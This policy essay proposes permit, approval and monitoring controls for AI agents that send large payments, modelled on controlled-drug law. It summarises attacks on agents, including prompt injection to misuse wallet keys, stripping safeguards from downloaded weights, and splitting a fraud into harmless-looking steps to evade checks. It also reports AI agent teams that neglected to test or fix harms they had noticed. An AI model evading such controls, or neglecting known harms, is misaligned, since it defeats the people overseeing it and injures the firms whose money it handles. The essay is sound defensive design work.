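A mandate works for buying a pair of sneakers, because the user can set the limits in advance and can lose at most $200. A large transfer to a new payee needs more than a mandate. Suppose the building firm has ordered a steel frame, and its agent is about to send a $48,000 deposit to a fabricator that the firm has never paid. A mistake could ruin the firm, and the bank has no earlier payments to compare this one with. A hypothetical permit for the transfer can take most of its parts from drug law.

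### Seven fields

The permit needs fewer items of information than a Schedule II prescription, which must have twelve before a pharmacy can consider filling it, according to the DEA. The twelve include the patient's address, the quantity and the doctor's signature, which can't be a stamp.

| Field | Entry on the permit | Drug control it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The payment agent's identifier, version and vendor | The nurse or secretary who may prepare an order but not sign it |
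| Principal | The building firm and its registration number | The DEA registration of a firm that must account for its drugs |
| Payee | The fabricator's legal name and account number | The patient's full name and address |
| Amount | $48,000, once | The drug, strength and quantity, with no refills |
| Purpose | Deposit for a steel frame under a named contract | The legitimate medical purpose |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. on Friday | The date of issue, to which the permit adds a deadline |
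| Approver | The owner and the bookkeeper, who sign separately | The doctor's name, registration number and signature |

The agent may fill in the form, but the approvers must get the account number themselves, from the signed contract or from the fabricator.

Under the current text of section 1306.04 in eCFR, a doctor also may not write a prescription to build up a stock of drugs for patients in general. Similarly, no permit should allow a transfer into an account that the agent controls, because the agent could then spend the money without asking anyone.

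*Provable Authority*, a white paper from the company ChainIT (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), works through a similar case. Its example agent may spend up to $5,000 at a time with approved vendors. The agent can prepare a $50,000 payment to a new vendor but can't release it. Software first checks the payee and sets aside $50,000 of the company's spending limit. The finance director and a second person then each approve the exact details, and any later change cancels both approvals. Finally, the software checks everything again and issues a credential that works only once, like Wu and colleagues' execution grants. The agent's own limit stays at $5,000.

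This is a company's design for its own product, not a trial of it. Blackburn and colleagues concede that the design can't prevent someone from deceiving an authorised approver about an invoice.

### What the bank would check

An ordinary program can compare a payment order with a permit. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested such a program in a simulated bank by replaying 4,371 attacks, written by people for the earlier prize contest, on 14 AI models. With nothing between the model and the payment tool, 140 of 76,842 trials ended in a transfer to a recipient the policy didn't allow. With the program in place, none of 69,297 trials did, and more than 25,000 payments to allowed recipients still went through. This partly answers the objection that the contest's strictest setting may have blocked everything.

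But the policies in this comparison listed the allowed recipients in advance, and the fabricator isn't on any list yet. So the program can't check whether the permit names the right account.

That is why the bank should have a duty to refuse, modelled on the pharmacist's corresponding responsibility. To check the timber supplier, the bank could phone a number from older records. It has no such records for the fabricator, so it would have to look the company up in a public register and ask the fabricator's bank whether the name matches the account. If the account was opened last week, the bank should hold the payment until it has an explanation, even though honest new companies also have new accounts.

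The bank can judge only part of the purpose. A pharmacist can recognise an absurd dose, but a bank doesn't know how much steel a building needs. *RAILS* (2026) points out that an agent can have valid authorisation, pay an honest merchant who delivers what it ordered, and still harm the user by ordering the wrong thing. Only the firm is likely to catch that mistake.

American payment law requires less than this. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-202. Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a payment order can bind a customer who never authorised it if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure and acted in good faith. According to the official comments, as published by the South Carolina Legislature, the rule is based on the assumption that such procedures are the best way to avoid losses from fraudulent orders. A bank that verifies signatures properly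 can therefore often leave the loss with the firm, so it has little financial reason to ask what a payment is for. A real duty to refuse would require a change in the law, or at least a contract in which the bank accepts part of the loss.

### One limit for twenty agents

The permit's shared record is modelled on prescription monitoring databases. Suppose the firm has 20 agents, each with a limit of $10,000 a day, and each sends $10,000 through a different bank. Each bank sees a payment within the limit, and nobody could find the $200,000 total without a shared record of the firm's payments. If the firm also had a joint limit of $50,000, the banks could use the record to allow five payments and refuse the other fifteen.

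A pharmacy reports a sale after it happens, within a day in Kentucky. But agents could send all 20 payments in the same second, so each bank would have to reserve part of the joint limit before paying. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, two requests for $4,000 arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains. The software handles them one at a time, and the second fails.

Banks already add up cash transactions in a similar way. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The rule covers all of a bank's branches but not other banks. A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) forbids splitting transactions to evade the reports. That rule would fit agents badly because it depends on purpose, and an agent might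 split a payment merely because smaller ones go through, but a joint total works whatever the reason for the split.

It can be hard to decide whose payments should be counted together. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the cash rules, had to rule on a case in which the owner of three companies with separate tax numbers used one company's money to pay the others' expenses. A firm that wanted its agents to be able to spend more could set up a new company for each agent.

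### Emergencies

Drug law defines an emergency narrowly. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 290.10*, a doctor may order a Schedule II drug by phone only if the patient needs it immediately, there is no appropriate alternative, and the doctor has no reasonable way to provide a written prescription. The doctor decides whether these conditions apply. According to Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *2017 Emergency Dispensing of Schedule II Medications* (2017), the pharmacist may dispense only enough for the emergency and must notify the DEA if no signed prescription follows.

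Suppose a half-built wall starts to lean on a Saturday. The bookkeeper is unreachable, and a scaffolding company that the firm has never used wants $6,000 before it will send a crew. Under a rule modelled on the drug rule, the owner would phone the bank, and the bank would call back on the number in its files. The agent couldn't declare an emergency itself. The bank would pay only for the weekend's work. The bookkeeper would have to sign by Tuesday, and if the signature didn't arrive, the bank would note that in the shared record.

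Thieves also often claim that a payment is urgent, and a panicked owner is easy to deceive. A low cap on emergency payments, perhaps $10,000, would probably protect the firm better than a careful definition of an emergency.

### Revoking permission

The owner should be able to cancel the permit at any time until the bank pays. The bank should be able to suspend an agent within seconds if it behaves strangely. Barring the whole firm from using agents is a much heavier penalty, so the firm should get notice and a hearing first, as doctors usually do before DEA revokes their registration.

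*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes automatic "circuit breakers" for agents that pass work to other agents. If one agent looked suspicious, the system would immediately cancel active permissions all along the chain. Similarly, under DEA's sample agreement for nurses, the nurse's authority ends as soon as the doctor loses their registration. Automatic cancellation could do a lot of damage if the suspicion were wrong, for example by stopping the firm's wages along with the suspect payment.

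Revocation works only if the bank checks for it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that some permission tokens don't require a call to a central server, which makes them quick to use but harder to revoke. They think the delay from the extra call is often acceptable for agents, and it certainly is when a firm is about to send $48,000 to a stranger.

### Review time and false alarms

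If a larger company's agents took 10,000 actions a day and a person spent two minutes reviewing each, the reviews would take about 333 hours a day. That would require 42 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks, and approval fatigue would probably make much of their work useless.

If only 100 of the 10,000 actions were large transfers to new payees, reviewers could spend 15 minutes on each, long enough to phone someone. This would take 25 hours, a day's work for just over three people. Payment law doesn't seem to require more review than this. The Arizona Banker (2014) describes an appeals case in which a bank's customer argued that a reasonable security procedure had to include human review of every payment order. The court rejected the argument.

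Software could make the first pass through all the actions, but when harm is rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, and a check catches 90% of them but also wrongly stops 1% of the rest:

- True alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need 336 hours to review them all, and ten harmful actions would still get past the check. Each false alarm would also hold up legitimate work, much as distributors' limits held up buprenorphine.

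A better catch rate would barely change the share of alarms that are false. A check that caught all 100 harmful actions would add only ten true alarms. If it wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier, there would still be about 4,000 false alarms.

Using the check only where harm is concentrated helps more. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful actions are among 10,000 transfers to new payees. Applied only to those transfers, the same check would produce 72 true alarms and about 99 false ones. The company would catch 72 harmful actions instead of 90, but about two alarms in five would be real, so reviewers would have a reason to keep reading them. For agents, which actions need a permit may matter more than which fields the permit contains.

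### A second AI as the checker

A second AI could review 10,000 actions far more cheaply than 42 people could, and possibly better, since Anthropic's classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But the second AI may not be an independent check. Gekker and colleagues argue that having one agent act and another review the action protects less than splitting those jobs between two people, because models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems.

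Suppose two checkers each miss 10 of 100 forged invoices. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one forgery gets past both. If the second checker misses eight of the ten that the first missed, eight get through, and the second check adds very little.

Agents may also leave a problem to one another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions set one target for catching cases and another for cost, and no program could meet both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program did.

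The teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. Across the five models in the study, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on this task.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible didn't close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was for the team's manager to write down the safety requirements at the start and for one agent to take charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program.

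None of the tasks involved payments, and the results varied a lot. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. The agents in these teams were building something together, whereas a bank's checker would work for a different organisation from the agent it checked. So the study gives reason for caution about AI reviewers, but it doesn't measure how well one would do at a bank.

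Still, it suggests how to set one up. The bank should make a single AI checker responsible for deciding whether to stop the payment, and give it written criteria and the power to hold the money. Several AI reviewers with overlapping duties could easily be worse than one. The checker should get its facts from the company register and the fabricator's bank, not from the agent's summary. A model from a different developer might share fewer of the agent's blind spots, but the bank shouldn't rely on it. The checker should therefore be able to stop a large transfer to a new payee, but not release one without the two human signatures.

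### When no bank is involved

The agent could instead hold the private key to the firm's cryptocurrency wallet and send the $48,000 from there. The permit can have the same seven fields, but nobody has to read it before the money moves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent reveal or misuse such a key.

The firm can restore a check if it wants one. *SoK* describes spending limits built into the blockchain. Blackburn and colleagues suggest a wallet that a custodian controls, or a separate service that must sign each transfer. The custodian or signing service would in effect be a new executing party, able to refuse a transfer as a bank can, but a criminal would use a wallet without either.

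Other actions have no obvious place for such a check. If an agent writes a malicious program on its owner's computer, the first outsider involved may be the victim. In that case, only the owner could check a permit before the attack, so protection has to come from the victim's own security, or from safeguards in the model and limits on its tools.

Those safeguards are weakest in models that anyone can download, and the developer can't recall a downloaded copy. Gekker and colleagues report that someone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can remove its safeguards with relatively few training examples, without losing any of the model's abilities.

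The $48,000 permit should still mostly work despite this, because the bank checks the payee, the approvers and the shared record, and none of these depends on the model. In Uchibeke's test, the program blocked every forbidden transfer, whichever of the 14 models requested it. But Uchibeke used the models through their developers' own services, and a retrained copy might attack the program in new ways.

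The agent field would be unreliable, however, since the owner of a downloaded model could enter any identifier, or log in as a person and not mention an agent. The simplest answer is to require the permit for every large transfer to a new payee, whoever starts it, just as Blackburn and colleagues' rules already apply to people as well as agents. Hiding an agent would then no longer avoid the permit, but firms that have never used an agent would have to fill in the form too.

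An agent that runs on a downloaded model and does something that needs nobody's cooperation is beyond the reach of any permit.

### Tablets and actions

The DEA can cap the national supply of oxycodone because a limited number of registered factories make it. Agents' actions aren't made in factories and cost almost nothing to produce, so nobody could set a quota for them. Inspectors also couldn't count them the way they count tablets. Payments are an exception, which makes the $48,000 transfer an unusually easy case.

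Actions are also hard to define. A laboratory can identify oxycodone, but there is no similar test for a "large transfer to a new payee". One payroll file may contain 300 payments, and an agent that signs a lease can commit the firm to $48,000 without moving any money that day. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose translating every request into a standard form listing the principal, action, resource and context. This would let one set of rules cover many kinds of software, but someone would still have to decide whether a lease counts as a payment.

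Dividing an action into steps can hide it more completely than dividing a prescription among pharmacies. If someone gets twenty oxycodone tablets from four pharmacies, a database can still add them up. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an attacker can break a harmful goal into parts that look harmless. A thief who controlled the firm's agent might have it change a supplier's phone number in the firm's records one week and the account number the next. The agent could then request a payment permit that matched the records, and a call to the number on file would reach the thief. Adding up payments wouldn't reveal the fraud, because the first two steps weren't payments.

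Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. Agents that take 10,000 actions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, take about 14 in the two minutes a person spends reviewing one. If the agents keep working while they wait, they may build on a step that the reviewer is about to refuse. If they stop, the company loses much of the benefit of using them. A one-day wait for the steel deposit would seldom matter, but the same wait for every change to the firm's records would make the agent almost useless. Some of the small steps that lead up to a fraud will therefore go through before anyone has looked at them.
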